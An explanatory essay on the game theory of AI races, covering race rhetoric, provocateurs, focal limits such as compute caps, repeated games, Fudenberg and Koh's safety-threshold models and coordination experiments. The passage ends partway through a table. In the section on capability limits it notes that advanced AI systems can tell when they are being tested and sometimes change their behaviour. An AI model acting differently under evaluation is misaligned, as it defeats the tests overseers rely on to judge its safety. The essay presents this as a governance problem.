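The phrase "AI race" may make racing focal because the other equilibrium, restraint, has no such familiar name. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four descriptions of AI: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. These counts are evidence that the idea was familiar, but not that any government acted on it.

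The phrase "AI race" doesn't specify what countries are competing for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for military supremacy from an economic one, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. American policy has reflected both ideas. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first. Officials under President Trump have instead defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell it widely. People who hear the phrase can therefore come to expect a race without knowing which actions count as racing.

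Some people go further and say that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. In a stag hunt, this means that p, the chance of the rival's restraint, is zero. A state that believes this claim will race, however much it would prefer mutual restraint. Someone who wants a race therefore only needs to convince a government that its rival will race, not that AI is safe or that victory would be glorious.

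Baliga and Sjöström recount a case from Thucydides. Envoys from Corcyra, which wanted help in a local conflict with Corinth, told the Athenians that war with Sparta was coming anyway and that they should act first. Corinth's envoys criticized the Spartans for waiting for Athens to attack. Corcyra and Corinth each had reasons to want a powerful ally to fight. The war did come, but this doesn't show that it would have come if nobody had believed the envoys.

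Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such certainty about a rival is unrealistic. They add that if one state races, the other may falsely conclude that mutual restraint was never feasible.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. These risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The two authors also look for ways to encourage collaboration by describing the rush to develop powerful AI differently.

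According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) finds no support for the claim that China is racing to AGI, either in public rhetoric or in public evidence about China's investment and concentration of resources. It also argues that the race narrative creates mistrust, which makes cooperation harder.

The article in Transformer, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, makes a similar case. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. The point about computing power is the most persuasive, because a government racing in secret might publish equally modest plans.

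### Does the language describe a race or cause one?

The opposing view is that people speak of a race because one is already under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI leadership. Abhivardhan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Development Policy, describes export controls, blacklists, investment restrictions and subsidies as core tools of statecraft in the contest over chips. China has also used its leverage over rare earths. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and China's responses lead to more aggressive measures. If this view is right, changing the vocabulary would do little to slow the race.

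It is hard to tell whether rhetoric causes an AI race or only describes one, because the race could look the same either way. But a government deciding whether to change its own language needs to know how much that language contributes to the race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University collection think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

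If governments increased spending on advanced AI, made their work more secret and stopped researchers from moving abroad only after officials began to speak of a race, that language may have helped cause these changes. Internal records could show whether officials chose a faster pace because of what they expected from the rival, or for reasons such as economic growth that would apply without one. The best test would be whether a government slowed down when it had convincing evidence that its rival was slowing down, as a state racing out of fear would.

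Chip controls are weak evidence on this question. A government that wanted to dominate its rival would impose them, but so might one that only feared falling behind.

There is anecdotal evidence that rhetoric matters. The US AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

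### How a provocateur can start a race

People who speak publicly about a race may have their own reasons for wanting one. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add a third party to their game of arming under private costs. The third party can only make a public statement, but that statement can cause a conflict that neither state wants.

The result requires strategic complements, meaning that each side's racing makes racing more attractive to the other. In their game, this holds when d, the loss from holding back while the rival races, is larger than μ, the gain from racing while the rival holds back.

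Suppose, as in an earlier example, that d = 10, μ = 0.5 and each state's cost of racing is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. Without a third party, each state races if its cost is below 2.4, which has a probability of 20 percent. Now add a provocateur in State A who wants A to race and State B to hold back. Everyone knows what the provocateur wants, but only A and the provocateur know A's cost. There is then an equilibrium that works as follows:

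1. The provocateur speaks only if this will change A's choice. If A's cost is very low, it will race anyway, and if its cost is very high, it will hold back anyway. In both cases a statement would only make B more likely to race, so the provocateur stays silent.
2. If the provocateur speaks, B infers that A has an intermediate cost and is about to race. B therefore races too unless its own cost is above 10, so the probability that it races is 83 percent.
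3. A learns nothing from the statement, but knows that B has heard it. With an 83 percent chance of facing a racing rival, A does better to race if its cost is at most 8.4.
4. If the provocateur stays silent, B infers that A does not have an intermediate cost. A state with such a cost would have held back if left alone, so ruling this out makes A seem more dangerous. B now races if its cost is at most 6.2, and A races if its cost is at most 5.4.

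The provocateur therefore speaks when A's cost is between 5.4 and 8.4.

| | **A races** | **B races** | **Both hold back** |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 20% | 20% | 64% |
| Provocateur speaks (25% of cases) | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Provocateur stays silent (75% of cases) | 60% | 52% | 19% |
| All cases with a provocateur | 70% | 60% | 14% |

Baliga and Sjöström compare the provocateur's silence to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. They prove that the provocateur makes every type of both states worse off, including A's most aggressive types, who would have raced anyway but now face a rival more likely to race. With these numbers, adding a second provocateur in B lowers the chance of mutual restraint further, to 10 percent, although in other cases adding one can raise it.

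Both states ignoring the provocateur is also an equilibrium. But if each expects the other to react, neither can safely ignore the message alone. An agreement to ignore it would be hard to trust, because each state wants the other to hold back regardless of what it plans to do itself. Leaders may also lose support if they seem weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that the equilibrium in which both states ignore the provocateur disappears if the political reward for reacting is greater than d − μ and the distribution of costs meets certain conditions.

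A provocation can even be a mildly encouraging sign that the leaders it is meant to influence are not already set on conflict. Militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, attacked India when Pakistan's leaders were occupied with other matters. On this theory, the attacks suggested that the ISI did not think those leaders were already determined to fight over Kashmir.

A peacemaker cannot use the same mechanism. Someone known to want restraint from both states would send the peaceful message whatever A's cost was, so B would learn nothing from it.

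### When a rival's racing encourages restraint

With strategic substitutes, each side's racing makes racing less attractive to the other, as in the game of chicken. A provocateur is then powerless, because a message that made B more likely to race would make A more likely to back down. A pacifist in A can still have an influence, because a peace rally may reveal that A will back down, which makes B more likely to race. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed unilateral disarmament during the Cold War.

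Whether actions in an AI race are complements or substitutes depends partly on how much a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example, where a second racer raised the risk from 10 to 15 percent, they are complements for every value of L. If a second racer raised the risk to 30 percent, they would be substitutes once L passed 40. News that a rival was racing would then weaken a government's case for racing, and could sometimes lead it to hold back.

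Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find a similar pattern in a model of a territorial dispute. The states' actions are complements if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. By analogy, a government would be easiest to provoke if it expected a decisive advantage from leading in AI and saw little danger in a race. Provocation also becomes ineffective if the rival is likely enough to back down.

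### Companies, officials and commentators

Some AI companies have an interest in a race, as the provocateur does. Transformer reports that Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that said a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI." These interests don't make the warnings false, and the article accepts that some of the people giving them are sincere.

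The model fits this rhetoric imperfectly, because listeners learn something from a statement only if the speaker would sometimes have stayed silent. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once in every proposal. If companies talk this way whatever their government intends, Chinese officials can't learn from it whether Washington is about to race.

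Frequent warnings could still affect expectations in other ways. A government may believe the claims in them about the rival's progress. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", though one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Warnings can also create a focal point. Schelling observed that a mediator can do this just by making a dramatic suggestion. The day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War." Such an advertisement might lead each government to expect a race even without providing new information.

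Officials fit the provocateur's role better because they know more about their government's intentions. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs have extra power when outsiders can't distinguish their actions from those of a country's leaders. In January 1965, for example, US naval patrols returned to the Tonkin Gulf to provoke an attack, and the North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether the highest levels of the US government had approved. Close ties between companies and the government could cause similar confusion about AI. For instance, Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, used to be a managing director at Scale AI.

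Commentators usually know less about what their government will do. A provocateur without this knowledge risks alarming the rival without changing what their own side does, so provocation is more likely to benefit them when tensions are already high. The prospect of criticism at home may also discourage politicians from arguing publicly for restraint. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives criticized him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

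### Possible limits for mutual restraint

The simplest candidate for a focal limit is a rule that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that every nuclear power would respect it. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Other states would also find it hard to verify compliance. Even if everyone complied, the rule would not slow the development of AI, so its main contribution to ending a race might be to set a precedent for other limits.

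A cap on the computing power used to train a model would restrain development directly, but two states would have to settle on one number among many. Existing laws make some numbers stand out. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, although both trigger legal duties rather than prohibit training.

A fixed cap would also lose its effect over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually let developers build more advanced AI without large data centers. The two states would then have to negotiate a lower cap, which might be less focal than the first. Because the United States has much more computing power than China, a cap set too high might restrain only American companies.

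A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly. For example, states could agree not to build a system that can design biological weapons, but they would need tests to show which systems had that ability. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. A state might therefore distrust its own results as well as its rival's.

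States could also ban AI systems from improving themselves without human supervision. This would address the fear that AI might advance too fast for anyone to control, but the limit is imprecise. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be here, because AI coding agents play a crucial role in building AI. "Supervision" could also mean that researchers check every change or that they only read a weekly summary. States could make the limit more precise by requiring a named official to approve the training of each new model, but a rival outside the laboratory would still have trouble telling whether the official had examined the model or just signed a form.

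## Racing and restraint over time

A limit on AI development does little good unless a state can respond when its rival breaks the limit. In most of the models so far, each side chooses only once. If the rivals can change their pace as they see each other's progress, the prospect of a response gives each a new reason to hold back. But as a race goes on, danger, spending and suspicion build up and can make the race harder to stop.

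### Retaliation and the decisive win

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in Skyrms's example, if another round is likely enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 5, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Each state either always races or follows a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the rival races and then racing forever. The table shows a state's expected total payoffs.

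| Chance of another round | Both use the trigger | Racing against the trigger | Using the trigger against a racer | Both always race | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | – |
| 50% | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 0.22 |

A state that races against a trigger strategy gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is above 1/3, the later losses outweigh the gain and the game becomes a stag hunt. A longer future also lowers the trust threshold, because a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses 2 only in the first round. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however long the future is.

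The threat of retaliation cannot deter racing if both states know which round will be the last. Both will race in that round, since no later round remains in which to retaliate. Because they will race in the last round anyway, threatening to do so cannot deter racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start.

AGI could weaken retaliation even if nobody knows when it will arrive. Abraham and colleagues point out that it would be a one-time event that ends the game, so a country that gets it first escapes any later punishment. In one version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round and both countries use the grim trigger. If ordinary AI brings in the same returns at either pace, their condition for restraint simplifies to:

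**c ≥ hg**

Here c is the loss from catastrophe, g is the gain from accelerating, not counting the risk, and h is the chance that AGI arrives within one round, before the rival can respond. In the one-shot version, restraint required c to be at least g. With repeated rounds, restraint is possible when g is up to ten times c if h is 10 percent, and up to twice c if h is 50 percent.

Abraham and colleagues keep h constant, but it would rise if research brought AGI steadily closer. If g is twice c and both governments know that h will pass 50 percent in a certain year, they will both race from that year on, whatever happens before it. With no later restraint to preserve, they will also race the year before, and so on back to the present, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

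Fear of retaliation can also hold back states that don't know each other's preferences. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) studies a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's game, in which each state's cost of arming is private. Repetition adds a fear of setting off an arms race, which can deter even a state that would like to be the only one armed. Balsgaard suggests this could explain why far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Second World War than people had predicted.

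In the one-shot game, the possibility that a rival would never arm made restraint safer. Balsgaard finds the opposite in the repeated game, because an aggressive state has little to fear from a rival that won't retaliate. In the 60 percent row of the table, a state that always races gets 12.5 against a rival that always holds back and 8 against one that uses the trigger. A state would therefore race if it saw more than a 44 percent chance that its rival would never retaliate.

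### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In a repeated game, every round is the same, but AI may become more dangerous as it advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models this possibility with two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. The paper only suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

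Each company chooses a speed from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a constant speed v between 0 and 1 that neither company can change. There is no risk while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, depends only on how far the leading company's capability is above the threshold.

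Each unit of a company's own capability multiplies its profit by e^α, and each unit of its rival's capability divides its profit by e^β. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing:** always develop at speed 1.
- **Pacing:** when the companies are level, race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed v. If they are somewhat above the threshold, pause until it catches up; if they are far above it, race. A company that is behind races until it draws level, while one that is ahead chooses the best time to slow down and let its rival catch up.

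### Three levels of danger

Whether each strategy is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use a strict test, in which a strategy must be the best reply from every possible position, including positions that the companies would reach only by departing from it. In the simplest case, the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the threshold, and there are three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
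- If λ is between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − v)α, only pacing is an equilibrium.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing a mutual race with mutual pacing. Two racing companies gain capability faster than two pacing companies by 1 − v, so their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this difference in growth, the extra growth is worth the danger.

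The upper cut-off concerns a company leading a rival that always races. If the company slows to the speed of the safety threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − v)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress harms the company equally whether or not the company slows, so β does not affect this cut-off.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, v is 0.5 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. The cut-offs are then 0.5 and 1. The table shows the total value of each path for two companies that start level at the threshold, per unit of their initial profit.

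| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, the companies are in something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh work through a similar case, in which a company with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the company that slowed down gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing all along.

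In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men could say this without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of what either company would do.

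At a hazard of 1.2, a race breaks down because each company can change the other's position by slowing down. If one company slows, the other is ahead, and the leader alone determines the danger. The leader then does better by slowing down too, even if it expects its rival to keep racing. The first company can therefore slow down without fearing a permanent race.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true when the hazard is high, but when the hazard is intermediate, restraint is rational only for a player that expects its rival to show restraint too.

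The cut-offs might differ for governments. A government that valued being ahead for its own sake would have a higher α and a higher β. If both rose by 1 in the example, the lower cut-off would stay at 0.5 but the upper would rise to 1.5, so expectations would decide the outcome over a wider range of hazards. But a disaster in the model costs a company only its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the harm to society, as a government might.

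The model also assumes that both sides know exactly where the safety threshold is. Two governments with slightly different private estimates of it would face the global-game problem as well as the timing problem.

### Why faster safety progress is not enough

When the safety threshold advances faster, companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the cut-offs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

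This result depends on the hazard being constant above the threshold. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps a racing company closer to the threshold. As v approaches 1, the loss from slowing down and the danger of racing shrink together. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close v gets to 1.

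With the same α, β and discount rate, racing is an equilibrium at v = 0.5 if each unit of distance adds less than about 7.5 to the hazard. At v = 0.9 the limit is about 4.7, and it never falls below 4. If each unit added 3, racing would therefore remain an equilibrium at any rate of safety progress below the companies' top speed. Faster safety research would still reduce the danger, but to avoid a race the companies would also need some reason to expect each other to pace.

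### Progress that the rival cannot see

The delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it can undermine restraint. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A company that abandons pacing can race unseen for that long. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company has a lead of (1 − v) times the lag, which the rival can't close.

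In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing company takes to add a unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be at most 0.09. If one unit were a year, these limits would be about seven months and one month. The example's discount rate is unrealistically high for a year, so the figures show only that a lower hazard leaves much less room for delay. When the hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing is possible at any lag, although racing is also an equilibrium by the weaker test Fudenberg and Koh use here.

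The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, because developers could lose control of a system inside the laboratory. For states, the relevant lag would be the time between the start of a secret project and its discovery. Inspections or outside evaluators might shorten this lag.

However, faster discovery does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn a rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each company assigns some probability to its rival being "crazy", a type whose dominant strategy is never to stop. If this probability is high enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it is low enough, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate probabilities, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.

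Suppose the two companies plan to stop racing on the same day. Each could instead keep going until it had confirmation that the other had stopped, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives faster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so the companies need very little trust. They can stop together even if each sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, as long as news takes at least 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. If news is faster than that, both prefer to wait for confirmation and the plan fails. Restraint becomes possible again once the average delay falls below about 0.6, because a company can then stop first without losing too much before its rival follows.

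### Sabotage

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish each other only by racing. Root considers harsher measures that the United States and China could take against each other in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026). Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other in equilibrium.

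Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated interaction, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and reduces stability. Conditions for cooperation appear only in the last version, which includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. This cooperation would support nonproliferation.

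Repetition thus worsens competition in Root's model but makes restraint possible in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Balsgaard. The threat of sabotage could have either effect. A state that could quickly disable its rival's data centers would have a stronger punishment than racing, but it could also use that ability to strike first, which would give the rival a reason to preempt it. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

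### Why a race can outlast its cause

Suppose State A starts to race because of a false report that State B is racing, and B responds by racing too. When A discovers that the report was false, it still has no reason to stop, because B is now racing. For the race to end, each state would have to expect the other to slow down.

By then, such an expectation may be hard to form, because each state has watched the other race, which a hostile state would certainly have done and a peaceful one might not have. Even an agreement to stop may not restore trust if news is slow. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will stop on an agreed date and, if B does stop, A has a 50 percent chance each year of learning about it. After a year without news, A should put the chance that B stopped at 2/3, and after two years at 1/2. With the payoffs in the first stag hunt table, A needs this chance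 to be at least 2/3 to keep from racing. A would therefore start racing again in the second year even if B had kept its word, giving B a reason to do the same.

Investments can change the payoffs. In the first stag hunt table, racing subtracts 2 from a state's payoff. If a quarter of this is the cost of building data centers, racing subtracts only 1.5 once they are built, and the trust threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If half of the cost is already spent, the threshold is 1, so a state would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would. This effect would be weaker if the data centers were also useful under restraint, for example to run ordinary AI products, because mutual restraint would then be worth more too.

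A race also creates organizations that depend on it. Companies with defense contracts and officials who run large AI programs may lose money or influence if the race ends, so they have a motive to warn that the rival is still racing, like the provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model. People in a program can also keep working the same way after its original purpose is gone, as when the Manhattan Project kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

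Finally, a race may push AI so far beyond what is safe that a pause no longer seems worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced companies following the pacing strategy will pause only if they are at most 0.06 units above the safety threshold. If they are farther above it, both prefer to race, even if they trust each other completely. They would give up growth by pausing, and the systems they had already built would remain dangerous until safety caught up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes from developing new systems, so stopping removes it at once. How late two states could stop and still benefit therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the AI they already have.

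## Experiments on coordination and racing

Many of the models allow both a race and mutual restraint, so they cannot predict which one people would choose. Researchers have studied this by paying people to play similar games. A player's hidden wish to win is always a possible explanation for a bad outcome between governments, but it is less plausible in these games because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

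### How well the trust threshold predicts choices

Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 students at Brown University play 16 different stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods, with a new partner each period. They paid each student for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. Two players who both hunted stag got 90 points each, and two who both hunted hare got 60 each. The payoffs when one player hunted stag and the other hunted hare differed between games, and so did the trust threshold. The table shows the share of students who chose stag in six of the games.

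| Trust threshold | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

The game with a threshold of 0.67 is equivalent to the one in the first stag hunt table, and by the end nine in ten students playing it were hunting hare. Across all 16 games, stag was generally more common when the threshold was lower, and this pattern grew stronger with experience. But students chose stag more often at 0.80 than at 0.47, perhaps because hunting stag alone lost them only 20 points at 0.80, compared with 40 at 0.47.

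Groups also settled on opposite outcomes in the same game. In a game with a threshold of 0.43, more than 90 percent of students in one session ended up choosing stag, compared with less than 20 percent in another. This is consistent with early choices shaping expectations that then sustain themselves.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances to win a fixed prize, which in theory removes any reason to avoid risk, and these students made much the same choices as the earlier ones.

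The surrounding games mattered more. When other students played only one game, with a threshold of 0.62, most learned to choose stag. Among students who played it alongside 15 other games, only 20 percent chose stag in the last period. In the first period, students were also more likely to choose stag in a game if the neighboring games on the screen favored it. Expectations can therefore carry over from one game to another, so the rivalry between the United States and China over trade and Taiwan could affect what each expects of the other on AI. Carry-over can also help. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of similar stag hunts converged on the better equilibrium when a convention emerged.

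The size of the stakes may matter too. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three stag hunts with the same threshold of 0.80 but different penalties for choosing the wrong action. Larger penalties made players more likely to settle on hare. A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, suggests another explanation. It found that larger penalties had no effect when the relative riskiness of the two actions stayed the same, but that people chose the safer action much more often when its payoffs varied less relative to the other action's. If governments behave the same way, racing will especially attract those that think it guarantees a tolerable result whatever the rival does.

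### Why larger groups do worse

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

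*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had dropped to the lowest level, 1. When the experimenters made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing the highest level, 7, 96 percent chose it by the fifth round. The students evidently understood the game. Yet when effort became costly again, 84 percent reached the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest.

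When pairs of students stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when students played for the same payoffs and changed partners every round.

A simplified version of the game, with only efforts 1 and 7, shows why group size matters. A player should choose 7 if the chance that everybody else will do so is at least 50 percent. That means being 50 percent sure of the other player in a pair, but about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14 in a group of 15, if the players choose independently. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six.

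For AI, the number of players depends on who can spoil mutual restraint. If only the two governments can, the two-player case is the better comparison. If any one of five companies could restart the race, and the payoffs were like these, each company would need to be about 84 percent sure that each of the others would hold back.

When payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum, Crawford reports, each group converged on a level determined by its first median, which was not always the lowest effort. One careless player could not ruin the result for the others, so a group that started with high effort could sustain it.

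Giving players an explicit way to coordinate can also change the outcome. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) varied the payoffs and number of players in a repeated game. A measure of players' uncertainty about each other predicted when they would cooperate, but it stopped doing so once the experimenters added an explicit way to coordinate.

### Public and private information

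In the theory of global games, a coordination game has only one equilibrium when players' private information contains small errors, but it can have several when they share precise public information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. People chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that they would get only if enough others also chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the size of the larger payoff, while in others each person saw only a private estimate of it.

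The difference between public and private information was small. People with public information were somewhat better at reaching the outcome that was best for all of them, and people with private information came closer to the theory's prediction. The results were about equally predictable in both cases, even though the theory allows several outcomes when information is public. Errors in private estimates may therefore do less to prevent restraint than the theory implies, and publishing estimates may do less to restore it.

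*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, by Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), tested how knowing what others know affects cooperation. Participants played merchants who could work alone for a sure profit or try to work together for a larger one, at the risk of losing out if their partner did not join in. Some learned privately that joint work would pay, some also learned that their partner knew, and others heard it in a public announcement, which made it common knowledge. Participants tried to work together most often after the public announcement. The merchants had no history of conflict, so the experiment does not show how much a public statement would help two suspicious rivals.

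### Do promises help?

Aumann doubted that a promise to cooperate could help if the speaker would want the listener to believe it whether or not it was true. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In three stag hunts, mutual cooperation paid 90 and mutual caution paid 70. A cautious player got 80 if the other cooperated, so even a player who planned to be cautious wanted a cooperative partner. The trust threshold, which is how likely the other player must be to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile, was high, ranging from 2/3 to 7/8. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent a written message saying what he intended to do.

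| Condition | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after sender's choice | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 10% | 2% |

Messages made a large difference in the stag hunt, even though nothing enforced them. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did, and most receivers did not believe them. So a promise was useful when the sender would want to keep it if the other player believed it. The difficulty for a government is knowing whether its rival is in that position.

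Messages were much less effective when the sender had already chosen. Two of the six groups in that condition cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and two were still mixed at the end. One side might similarly doubt the other's announcement of restraint if it suspected that a secret project was already under way.

Results also depend on how people communicate. Charness reports that in an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, both players sent messages, and 81 percent of the messages promised cooperation. Only 42 percent of players cooperated, compared with 19 percent without messages. Charness used the same payoffs but allowed only one written message per pair, and 90 percent of players cooperated. But two-way messages worked better in a game where a cautious player had nothing to gain from misleading the other. Cooper and colleagues found that both players cooperated in 90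 percent of pairs with two-way messages and 53 percent with one-way messages.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a game designed to resemble an AI race. Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choices and positions.

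The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leader won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and earned more if they were unsafe. But a winner who had been unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. In the 60 percent version, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

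The first four payoff columns below show a player's expected points if each player sticks to one kind of development throughout. The trust threshold is calculated from these payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Trust threshold | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 | – | 64% |
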